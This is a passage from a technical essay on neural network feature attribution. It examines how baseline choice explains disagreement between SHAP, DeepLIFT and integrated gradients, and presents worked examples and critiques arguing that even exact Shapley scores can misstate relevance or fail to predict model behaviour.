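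Recent papers keep the theorem but claim less for it. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) separates the choice of value function from the rule for dividing up the total, and notes that the usual axioms govern only the division, so a good rule cannot fix a badly chosen value function. The paper also treats completeness as the one essential property, and suggests that SHAP appealed to people mainly because it breaks a prediction into parts, and less because of the Shapley weights. The quiz gives a reason to doubt that completeness is the only essential property, because (5, 0, 0) is complete too. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey restate the 2017 theorem with a fixed value function among its assumptions, and describe a disagreement between methods as a choice between sets of axioms.

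*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) questions the Shapley rule even after the value function is settled. Shapley values are linear in $v$ and reduce $2^d - 1$ numbers to $d$, so many different value functions must share the same scores. For example, a model that adds 1 for each symptom gets the same scores as the sickness score, (1, 1), although one symptom alone produces 1 in that model and 5 in the sickness score. A common test of attributions adds features in ranked order and scores the ranking higher if the output rises early. The paper proves that, with three or more features, the value function can be changed so that the Shapley values stay the same but the best order for this test moves to a different group of orders. Consistency fixes how scores must respond when a feature's effects all grow, but it does not make the scores sufficient for deciding which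 features to switch on first.

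## The case that SHAP and DeepLIFT agree once baselines match

DeepLIFT and SHAP can return different scores because they measure from different baselines, and then both sets of scores may be right. Under the argument for Shapley values, by contrast, any gap between the two methods is an error in DeepLIFT. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most of the disagreement between attribution methods for neural networks comes from differences in baseline.

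### Methods that contradict one another

They were responding to earlier comparisons that had found little agreement between methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) applied LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two fast approximations of SHAP and attention weights to two kinds of neural network trained on language tasks. It compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. In most cases, none of the methods agreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and asked how practitioners deal with it. They compared six methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

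Koenen and Wright first reproduce the disagreement between attribution methods applied to the same network. They use COMPAS, a common dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who will reoffend. Their network had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and reached an F1 score of 74.36%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

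Nobody knows the correct attribution for a network like this, so the comparison cannot show whether any of the methods are wrong. They could disagree without error if they use different baselines. For example, no defendant is 0 years old, so a zero baseline gives age some credit or blame for everybody. If the baseline is an average defendant, age gets almost no credit or blame for a person of average age. The number of previous offences behaves differently because it is often zero. Changing the baseline can therefore reorder the two features while the model stays the same.

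### One function with several correct attributions

Koenen and Wright make the point with a function whose effects anyone can read off:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

The last term is random noise, which is not an input and gets no score. $X_2$ has a mean of 2. For an example with $x_2 = 2$, its score is 2 against a baseline of zero and 0 against a baseline of its mean. Both scores are correct because $X_2$ adds 2 to the output compared with an input of zero and nothing compared with a typical input.

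The function is additive, which means that it has the form $F(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, with a separate function for each feature. As with a linear function, each feature's effect is then the same in every order, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

for single-baseline and marginal SHAP respectively. Integrated gradients also gives the left-hand formula, because adding up the slope of $g_i$ from $b_i$ to $x_i$ recovers the change in $g_i$. DeepLIFT gives it too if the network has separate units for each input, since completeness then applies to each $g_i$ on its own. A trained network usually mixes several inputs in one unit, and for such networks the agreement has to be checked by experiment.

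Methods differ in which baselines they permit, and Koenen and Wright sort them into four groups on that basis. Plain gradients have no baseline. Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients let the user choose one baseline, while SHAP and DeepSHAP average over a background set. To see what this does to their example, take $x_2 = 2.5$ and $x_3 = 1.5$, and suppose that $X_3$ has mean 0 and variance 1:

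| Method | Baseline | Score of $X_2$ | Score of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | zero | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, single-baseline SHAP | zero | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, single-baseline SHAP | mean of each feature | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| DeepSHAP, marginal SHAP | background set | 0.5 | 1.25 |

DeepLIFT ranks $X_2$ above $X_3$ with a baseline of zero and below it with a baseline at the mean. Someone who compared DeepLIFT at zero with SHAP on a background set would therefore find that they disagree about the most important feature, but the disagreement would come from the baselines rather than from either method. The only value that is hard to defend is the 4.5 from gradient times input, which is meant to measure the effect of $X_3$ relative to zero but returns $2x_3^2$, twice the actual effect.

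The last two rows differ because the output at the average input is not the average output, as with the threshold unit. For the square, the gap is the variance of $X_3$, which is 1 here. To match baselines exactly, both methods must therefore use the same baseline input or the same background set. Matching the averages is enough only for linear effects.

In an additive function, moving the baseline from $b$ to $b'$ changes feature $i$'s score by $g_i(b_i) - g_i(b'_i)$. This shift does not depend on $x$, so it is the same for every example. For additive functions, SHAP, integrated gradients and a well-behaved DeepLIFT can therefore disagree only by a constant for each feature. These constants can easily change the order of the features within an example, and rank correlation measures that order.

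### Scaling and encoding also move the baseline

Most people rescale their data before they train a network, which can unintentionally change the baseline, and with it the scores for the same function and example. The usual method, standardisation, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. An input of zero then stands for the average, so gradient times input scores $X_2$ at 0.5 in the example above, compared with 2.5 on the raw data. Another method, min-max scaling, maps the smallest value in the data to 0 and the largest to 1. If $X_2$ ran from −1 to 5, zero would stand for −1, and the score would be 3.5.

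A linear effect is only shifted in this way, but a curved one can change more. Suppose $X_3$ had a mean of 1, and take $x_3 = 0.5$. Gradient times input gives $2x_3^2 = 0.5$ on the raw data and $2x_3(x_3 - 1) = -0.5$ on standardised data. The difference is $-2x_3$, which varies between examples, so adding a constant would not reconcile the two. DeepLIFT and SHAP avoid this problem as long as the user converts the baseline along with the data.

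The way categories are coded as numbers also matters. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, which is 1 for members of that category and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output is 0 for category A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A network can represent this with weights (0, 1, 2) and no bias, or with weights (5, 6, 7) and a bias of −5. Both networks give the same output for every real example, because exactly one column is always 1. But against a baseline of zero in all three columns, a member of B scores 1 in the first network and 6 in the second. That baseline belongs to no category, so the data don't determine the output there. If the baseline is category A and we add up the scores of the three columns, B scores 1 in both networks.

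Dummy encoding drops one of the columns, say A's. All zeros then means category A, which removes the ambiguity, but zero-baseline methods always give members of A a score of zero. Whether a category gets any credit therefore depends on which column the analyst dropped.

For this reason, Koenen and Wright include common scaling and encoding techniques in their simulations and treat them as a separate influence on explanation quality. If a study reports "gradient times input" or "DeepLIFT with a zero baseline" without saying how the data were prepared, readers can't tell what the scores were measured against.

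### Twelve features and 200 networks

In their next simulation, Koenen and Wright tested whether attributions recover known effects when the network has to learn them from data. The data come from additive functions of twelve features, with linear, piecewise linear and discontinuous effects. Coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 give weak, medium and strong effects. They trained 200 networks and measured the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the true effects.

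The shapes of the effects test different things. On a linear effect the slope is the same everywhere, so the plain gradient cannot tell an example with a large contribution from one with a small contribution. Gradient times input can. A discontinuous effect defeats both of them, because the slope on either side of a jump can be zero, as it was in the saturated network. DeepLIFT and SHAP can recover the jump. (A ReLU network can only imitate a jump with a steep ramp, which makes the fit itself imperfect.)

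The coefficients test the network as much as the attribution. An effect with a coefficient of 1 contributes 100 times as much variance to the output as an effect of the same shape with a coefficient of 0.1. Training to reduce the squared error therefore does little to make the network learn the weak effect accurately, and a faithful attribution will reproduce the network's mistakes. Koenen and Wright report the networks' $R^2$, the share of output variance that a model explains, so that readers can account for the quality of the fit.

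Pearson correlation suits their argument, but it is lenient. It does not change when we add a constant to a feature's scores or multiply them by a positive number. In an additive function, changing the baseline only adds a constant to each feature's scores, so the "wrong" baseline does not lower a method's correlation. That is reasonable for testing whether methods agree apart from their baselines, but it also hides real errors. Gradient times input gives $2x_3^2$ for an effect of $x_3^2$, and the correlation between them is exactly 1. A method could double one feature's scores and halve another's, rank the features wrongly in most examples, and still have a correlation of 1 for each feature.

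The result is also partly guaranteed in advance. The formulas above imply that if a network learned an additive function perfectly, exact SHAP would reach a correlation of 1 for every feature with any baseline. Any shortfall for SHAP in this simulation must therefore come from the network's fit and the sampling error in the estimates. DeepLIFT may also fall short because of how it treats units that mix inputs, so the simulation is a better test of DeepLIFT than of SHAP.

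The functions contain no interactions and the inputs are uncorrelated, which removes most reasons for SHAP and DeepLIFT to disagree other than their baselines. If the inputs were correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP would no longer agree with each other, and "the same baseline" would need a more careful definition. Koenen and Wright acknowledge these limits, which restrict what we can conclude from the simulation about a dataset like COMPAS, where age and previous offences are likely to be correlated and may well interact.

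### Telling useful inputs from useless ones

In the last simulation, the methods only have to identify which of 20 features affect the output, rather than recover a full set of effects. They are again scored by F1, this time on the features they select. If ten features mattered and a method picked out eight, six of them correctly, its precision would be 6/8, its recall 6/10 and its F1 score about 0.67. Over 500 repetitions, DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule did best, ahead of both DeepLIFT with a single baseline and model-agnostic SHAP, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

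DeepSHAP is essentially DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines, so its better performance than DeepLIFT fits the view that the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of method. In some cases, the two also use different rules for nonlinear units, so the baselines don't explain all of the improvement.

DeepSHAP also outperformed model-agnostic SHAP, even though it only approximates Shapley values. With 20 features, model-agnostic SHAP is in practice an estimate too, and its sampling errors can give a useless feature a nonzero score. DeepSHAP's errors come from its rules, and there is little room for such errors on additive functions. The result is a good reason to use DeepSHAP with RevealCancel when the effects are roughly additive and time is short, but it does not show that DeepSHAP is more accurate than exact SHAP would be.

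This test also doesn't match the argument about baselines, because "useful" describes a feature's role in the function as a whole, whereas SHAP and DeepLIFT explain single outputs. A feature can matter to the function and still deserve a score of zero on a particular example, as $X_2$ does at its mean.

### A climate benchmark with the same kind of function

Climate researchers Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes had already built a larger test from additive functions in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021). They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, using the spatial correlations of real observations. Each grid point has its own piecewise linear function with five break points, and the output is the sum of all 458 functions. Each function is zero at zero, so with a zero baseline the true contribution of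 a grid point is the value of its function.

A network with six hidden layers learned the relationship from 900,000 of the maps and explained just over 99% of the variance on the remaining 100,000. A linear regression explained 65%, so the function was far from linear even though it was additive.

The benchmark covered eight methods: the gradient, the smoothed gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, two rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, an older backward-pass method), deep Taylor decomposition, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and measures the change in the output. It did not include DeepLIFT or SHAP, so its results bear on them only indirectly, through related methods.

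Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the simpler LRP rule all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. The gradient and its smoothed version averaged almost zero. This correlation is computed across the grid points of one map, so using a different baseline for each feature would have lowered it, unlike a correlation computed for one feature across many examples. The four best methods did well partly because their baseline matched the one used to define the truth. According to the paper, gradients measure sensitivity instead, so their near-zero result does not mean that they are broken.

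Occlusion also shows that the missing 0.2 in the correlation came from the network's error. On the true function, setting grid point $i$ to zero changes the output by exactly that point's contribution, so the correlation would be 1. The network's $R^2$ of 99% was evidently not enough to get all 458 contributions right. The same may be true of Koenen and Wright's networks.

### Evidence from networks that are not built to be additive

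A follow-up comes closer to testing the claim about baselines directly. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on 70 climate simulations to read the forced part of the global mean temperature, meaning the part due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, from a map of one year's temperatures. They then explained its prediction of 15.4 °C for one map from 2022, using integrated gradients and DeepSHAP with four different baselines:

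| Baseline map | Network's output there | Sum of the scores | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Mid-latitude land and oceans, including the Himalayas and eastern Asia |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and two ocean regions |

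Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP produced almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, but the maps changed a great deal between baselines. The Himalayas matter a lot in explaining why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880, but not much in explaining why it was warmer than zero. Comparing integrated gradients on one baseline with DeepSHAP on another would therefore have shown a large disagreement caused by the baselines rather than the methods.

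The network had only two hidden layers, of eight and five units, and Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the close match is probably due to this simple design and a nearly linear task. DeepSHAP with a single baseline is also nearly the same method as DeepLIFT. So the experiment shows that DeepLIFT-style scores can agree with integrated gradients, but it doesn't show how close either is to exact Shapley values.

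*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that give a simple model of convection and are a standard example of chaos. With only three inputs, computing exact Shapley values requires just eight sets of features. The equations contain products of variables, so the system is not additive. The researchers trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, and derived reference explanations from the equations alone.

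Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients, both measured from the average state, formed one group. Gradient times input and LRP, which have a built-in baseline, formed another, and plain gradients belonged to neither. The sizes of each method's scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for its own group, except for one LRP rule, which did worse. With a reference built for another group, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Changing the reference affected the signs of the scores less. They matched the reference for the method's own group in 90% to 100% of cases and a reference for another group in 65% to 76%.

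These numbers support the claim that methods used to answer the same question give similar results, even with some interactions. They do not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the reference methods also use different formulas: one multiplies a slope by the current state, while another adds up slopes along a path. DeepLIFT was not in the comparison. Higgs and colleagues note that integrated gradients and SHAP are guaranteed to coincide only for additive models and can diverge when features interact strongly.

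In their survey, Sarpong and Commey give a rule for when two methods conflict: check that they share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution before interpreting the difference. By that rule, much of the published disagreement is uninformative. But SHAP and DeepLIFT can disagree even when they share a baseline and the function has only two inputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (3, −1) and exact SHAP gives (2.5, −0.5), because the methods divide the effect of the interaction differently.

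## The case that even exact SHAP scores can mislead

The comparisons so far have mostly measured DeepLIFT's error as its distance from exact Shapley values. Two groups of critics argue that even exact values can mislead. Joao Marques-Silva and his coauthors compare the scores with what logically determines a prediction. Blair Bilodeau and his coauthors ask how much anyone can infer from the scores about a model's behaviour near the example being explained.

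### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

They explain the output at (1, 1), which is 1. Whenever $x_1 = 1$ the output is 1, so the value of $x_1$ settles the matter and $x_2$ makes no difference. To compute the SHAP scores, they treat all four inputs as equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP coincide. The average outputs are

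$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac34, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac54, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

and the Shapley values follow from the two possible orders:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac54\bigr) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4, as completeness requires. But the entire 1/4 is assigned to the feature that makes no difference to the output, while the one that determines it scores 0.

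The score of $x_1$ is zero because its effects in the two orderings cancel. If we know neither input, we expect an output of 3/4, and learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises that expectation by 1/4. If we already know that $x_2 = 1$, we expect 5/4, and learning that $x_1 = 1$ lowers it by 1/4. The score of $x_2$ comes entirely from the ordering in which we learn $x_2$ first, when $x_1$ could still be 0.

The complaint rests on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the example keeps the output the same, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if we remove any member. At (1, 1) the only minimal sufficient set is $x_1$ on its own, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Using minimal sets of features whose change can alter the output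 would give the same result, because exactly the same features appear in those sets.

Huang and Marques-Silva began the argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which listed four ways exact Shapley values can misstate relevance. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, or a higher score than a relevant one. A relevant feature can score zero, even when an irrelevant one has a nonzero score. The Shapley values for the two-input table, from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), have all four faults at once. Huang and Marques-Silva also proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables.

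The misplaced score can also be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) sets the outputs at (0, 0) and (0, 1) to $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, and the other two to 1. The scores at (1, 1) are then $(0, \alpha)$ for any nonzero $\alpha$, and $\alpha = 1/4$ gives the table above. With $\alpha = -100$, the irrelevant feature would appear to lower the output by 100.

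An exact zero does take careful tuning. If we write the outputs at (0, 0) and (0, 1) as $1 + p$ and $1 + q$, the scores at (1, 1) are

$$\phi_1 = -\frac{p + 3q}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{q - p}{8}$$

so $x_1$ scores zero only if $p = -3q$. A wrong ranking is much easier to get. In absolute size, $x_2$ outranks $x_1$ whenever $p$ and $q$ have opposite signs and $p$ is the larger in size. If we draw the two numbers independently from the same bell curve around zero, this happens in a quarter of cases. That figure applies to this one family of tables. Huang and Marques-Silva left the frequency of such functions in general as a question for further research.

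Their larger examples include classifiers, where the argument is sometimes weaker. One classifier has three features and four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. For the instance they choose, the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score about 0.08 and −0.5. Renumbering the classes would change these scores without changing the classifier, which Marques-Silva and colleagues see as another flaw in SHAP. But a user can avoid this dependence on class numbers by explaining the score or probability of one class. That fix doesn't apply to the two-input table, because its output is a numerical value rather than a class label.

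The flaw does not depend on having only a few discrete inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous function of two inputs between 0 and 2, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. It equals 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. With its parameter set to 1/4, as they propose, the four average outputs are the same as in the table, so the scores at (1, 1) are again (0, 1/4). (The averages they print beside it, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, belong to a parameter of 1/2.)

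Many people do not act on one example's scores, however. They average the absolute scores over the data and discard the features with a small average, a practice whose safety Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examine in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In the table, the exact scores are:

| Example | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | −3/4 |
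| (0, 1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average absolute score | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Nobody would discard $x_1$ because of these averages, but someone who sees a zero score on a single example could wrongly conclude that $x_1$ didn't matter for that example. An applicant or a patient could make this mistake, since they would see the score for their own case.

### DeepLIFT on the same table

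None of these papers applies DeepLIFT to the table, but we can do so by writing the table as a small network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - 1.5\,(1 - x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This reproduces all four outputs. To match the background that Létoffé and colleagues use, we compute the scores at (1, 1) using each of the four inputs as the baseline in turn, then average them.

Only the baseline (0, 0) causes difficulty. The linear part gives 3/2 to $x_1$. The sum inside the ReLU, $x_2 - x_1$, is 0 at both the baseline and the example, because the changes in the two inputs cancel. Rescale would have to divide zero by zero, so it uses the slope of the ReLU instead. At zero, that slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. With a slope of 0, the unit passes nothing back and the scores are (3/2, 0). With a slope of 1, it passes back −2 to $x_1$ and +2 to $x_2$, giving (−1/2, 2).

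RevealCancel separates the change of +1 from the change of −1 and assigns them effects of 1/2 and −1/2 on the unit. Doubling these effects and adding the linear part gives (1/2, 1), which is also the single-baseline SHAP attribution.

With the baseline (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes and the output falls from 3/2 to 1, so every complete method that assigns zero to unchanged inputs returns (−1/2, 0). With the other two baselines, the output does not change and both scores are zero.

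| Baseline | Exact SHAP and RevealCancel | Rescale, slope 0 | Rescale, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1/2, 1) | (3/2, 0) | (−1/2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (−1/2, 0) | (−1/2, 0) | (−1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (0, 1/4) | (1/4, 0) | (−1/4, 1/2) |

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule has the same fault because it agrees with exact SHAP. On this network, approximating Shapley values more closely makes DeepLIFT misstate relevance more.

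Rescale gives all the credit to the relevant feature if we take the slope at a single point to be 0. This result doesn't count in its favour, because the other convention for that slope gives a worse attribution than exact SHAP, with a negative score for the feature that determines the output and a large positive score for the other. Single-baseline SHAP doesn't avoid the problem either, since with the baseline (0, 0) it gives $x_2$ twice the score of $x_1$.

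### Corrected scores and what they leave out

Despite the titles of the 2023 papers, the critics now blame the value function and not the Shapley formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the formula, and with it the uniqueness theorem, but replace the average output with a yes-or-no question:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

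In the two-input table, $v_a$ is 1 for $\{1\}$ and $\{1, 2\}$ and 0 for the other two sets, so the corrected scores are (1, 0) for every $\alpha$. Researchers have used the same kind of value function to measure voting power since the 1950s. A coalition of parties has value 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot. If the parties join one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining.

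As their designers intended, the corrected scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. They also work for classes without a numerical order, and renumbering the classes does not change them. But they no longer measure how much the output changes. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

For the function $100x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), where each input is 0 or 1, keeping the output at exactly 101 requires fixing both inputs, so the corrected scores are (1/2, 1/2). Marginal SHAP gives (50, 0.5), which most people would find more useful. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance $\delta$, so that outputs within $\delta$ of the original count as unchanged. With $\delta = 1$, fixing $x_1$ is enough, and the corrected scores become (1, 0). Neither set of corrected scores shows that $x_2$ has a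 small effect.

The tolerance also matters for the network above if its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the corrected scores are (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is 1.005, and changing $x_2$ can lower it to 0.985. With no tolerance, both features are then necessary, and the scores jump to (1/2, 1/2) despite the small change in input. A tolerance of 0.05 restores (1, 0). So the claim that exact SHAP gives a feature the wrong importance assumes a choice of which output changes are large enough to count.

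Checking sufficiency is hard for complex models because it involves every possible input. For these models, Létoffé and colleagues use nuSHAP, which accepts a set of features as sufficient if every row in a sample that matches the example on those features also has the same prediction. It then estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders of the features. If the sample is a training set with continuous features, few rows will share any exact value with the example, so almost every set will look sufficient. *The Explanation Game* deals with this by letting the user define which values are close enough to count as equal.

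Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 50 examples from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. The models were logistic regressions, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and a convolutional network. Both tools used the same samples. The researchers measured agreement between the two tools' rankings of the top five features by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list.

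The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset and about 0.7 for another decision tree. For the boosted trees, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether SHAP's ranking used raw or absolute scores. On the digits, it was 0. The researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, but this does not fit the decision tree results, and two methods can easily choose different top-five lists from a digit's 784 pixels. The experiment shows that the choice of value function often changes the ranking in practice, but it cannot show that SHAP's ranking is wrong, because the comparison relies on a definition of relevance that defenders of SHAP would dispute.

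### The same score for opposite slopes

Bilodeau's argument starts from what people want to use attributions for, such as predicting whether the output would rise if a feature increased a little. It doesn't depend on a logical definition of relevance.

Consider two functions of one input at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4 - x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the example, so every complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both cases. But if $x$ increases from 2 to 2.5, $f$ rises to 2.5 and $g$ falls to 1.5. Someone who sees only the output and the score cannot tell which will happen.

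Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalised this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They studied methods that are complete and linear, such as marginal SHAP and integrated gradients, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They proved that for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, any such method can fail to beat random guessing about the model's behaviour. The result applies to describing how a model behaves near an example, finding features that the model should not be using, and recourse, which means advising a person what to change to get a different decision.

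The proof works by altering the model away from the example. We start with any model that behaves as we like near $x$, then add a term that depends only on feature $j$, is zero near $x_j$, and has an average of $c$ over the background set. The model's outputs near the example do not change. SHAP and integrated gradients attribute the whole of the new term to feature $j$, so its score falls by $c$. Since $c$ can be any number, we can give feature $j$ any score without changing the behaviour that the user cares about, and we can do the same for the other features. The function $g$ above has this form. Near $x = 2$ it equals $4 - x$, which on its own would give a score of −2. The added term $-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is zero from 1 upwards and −4 at the baseline, so it raises the score from −2 to 2.

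The construction works only if at least one baseline lies outside the region whose behaviour we want to predict. If they were all inside, any change at the baselines would also change that behaviour.

Suppose a rule takes an attribution and returns "rising" with some probability. If two models have the same attribution, the rule returns "rising" for both with the same probability $p$. If the output rises in one model and falls in the other, the rule is right with probability $p$ for the first and $1 - p$ for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would with random guessing. This is true of any such rule, because the scores don't contain the information needed to tell the two models apart.

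One might object that nobody trains a network to have a hidden bump at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the plainer family $ax^n - x$, for which the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time as a guide to the sign of the slope. A simple case gives the same figure. Take a baseline of 0 (their proof likewise has the baseline values average zero) and an example at $x = 1$. The score and the slope are

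$$f(1) - f(0) = a - 1, \qquad f'(1) = na - 1$$

The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds $1/n$, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds 1. In between, the score is negative although the output is rising. With $n = 2$ and $a = 0.75$, for example, the score is −0.25 and the slope is +0.5. If $a$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the sign is wrong with probability

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1 - \tfrac1n\Bigr)$$

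This is 1/4 for $n = 2$ and 9/20 for $n = 10$, and it approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows.

These examples also apply to DeepLIFT, because all complete methods give the same score when there is only one input, as they did for the threshold unit. We can check this for $g$. The linear part contributes −2. The sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 1/2. The ReLU part therefore contributes $2 \times (-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-4) = 4$, and the total is 2.

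With several inputs, DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network computes its function, so the theorem's linearity assumption does not strictly apply to DeepLIFT. The construction still works if we compute the extra term in a separate branch and add its output at the end. DeepLIFT's Linear rule adds up the branches' contributions, and completeness within the new branch assigns that branch's whole change in output to feature $j$.

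The plain gradient does distinguish $f$ from $g$, since it is +1 for one and −1 for the other. It succeeds here because it measures the slope at a single point, which is also why Shrikumar and colleagues rejected it. In the saturated network, that slope misses the change in output between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT and SHAP measure that change, but Bilodeau's examples rely on the fact that it need not resemble the slope, so one number cannot report both.

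### Correct scores that rule nothing out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask more broadly whether we can learn anything from an explanation about the model's predictions at other points. They assume the user knows what kind of model it is, such as a decision tree, and has seen its prediction for one example. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other points, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the user would otherwise have considered possible. This is a low bar, because an explanation passes even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the example.

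They prove that exact marginal SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the average output, the scores at an example depend only on the model's outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with it. A random sample of points with continuous features almost never includes such a point. A deep enough tree can put each sampled point in its own tiny box and give it any prediction without changing anything that affects the scores.

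The result also holds for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth, the case in which SHAP seemed most reliable. In a test against the known effects $g_j$, the marginal SHAP scores of such a model would count as perfectly correct. But each score gives only the height of $g_j$ above its average at one value of the feature, and if $g_j$ can have any shape, that height implies nothing about $g_j$ at even a nearby value. A score can therefore be faithful to the model's output on one example and still not help predict its output on another. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

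We can infer more from the scores if we know the function is simple. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a large enough sample can use them all. The tree then has no spare leaves for matching a given set of scores, and the scores begin to rule out some predictions. Linear functions are even simpler. If we knew that the function with a score of 2 at $x = 2$ was linear, we could divide the score by the distance from the baseline to get a slope of 1, which would rule out $g$.

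Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about how complex the model is. They also prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because the slope can change right next to the example. We can use the gradient to tell $f$ from $g$ only because we know both are straight lines around $x = 2$.

Their result is also a reason for caution about tests on simple functions, where the tester knows the whole formula and can see what each score means. A user with an unrestricted model may get the same score but lacks the knowledge of the formula needed to interpret it.

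### Which question the scores answer

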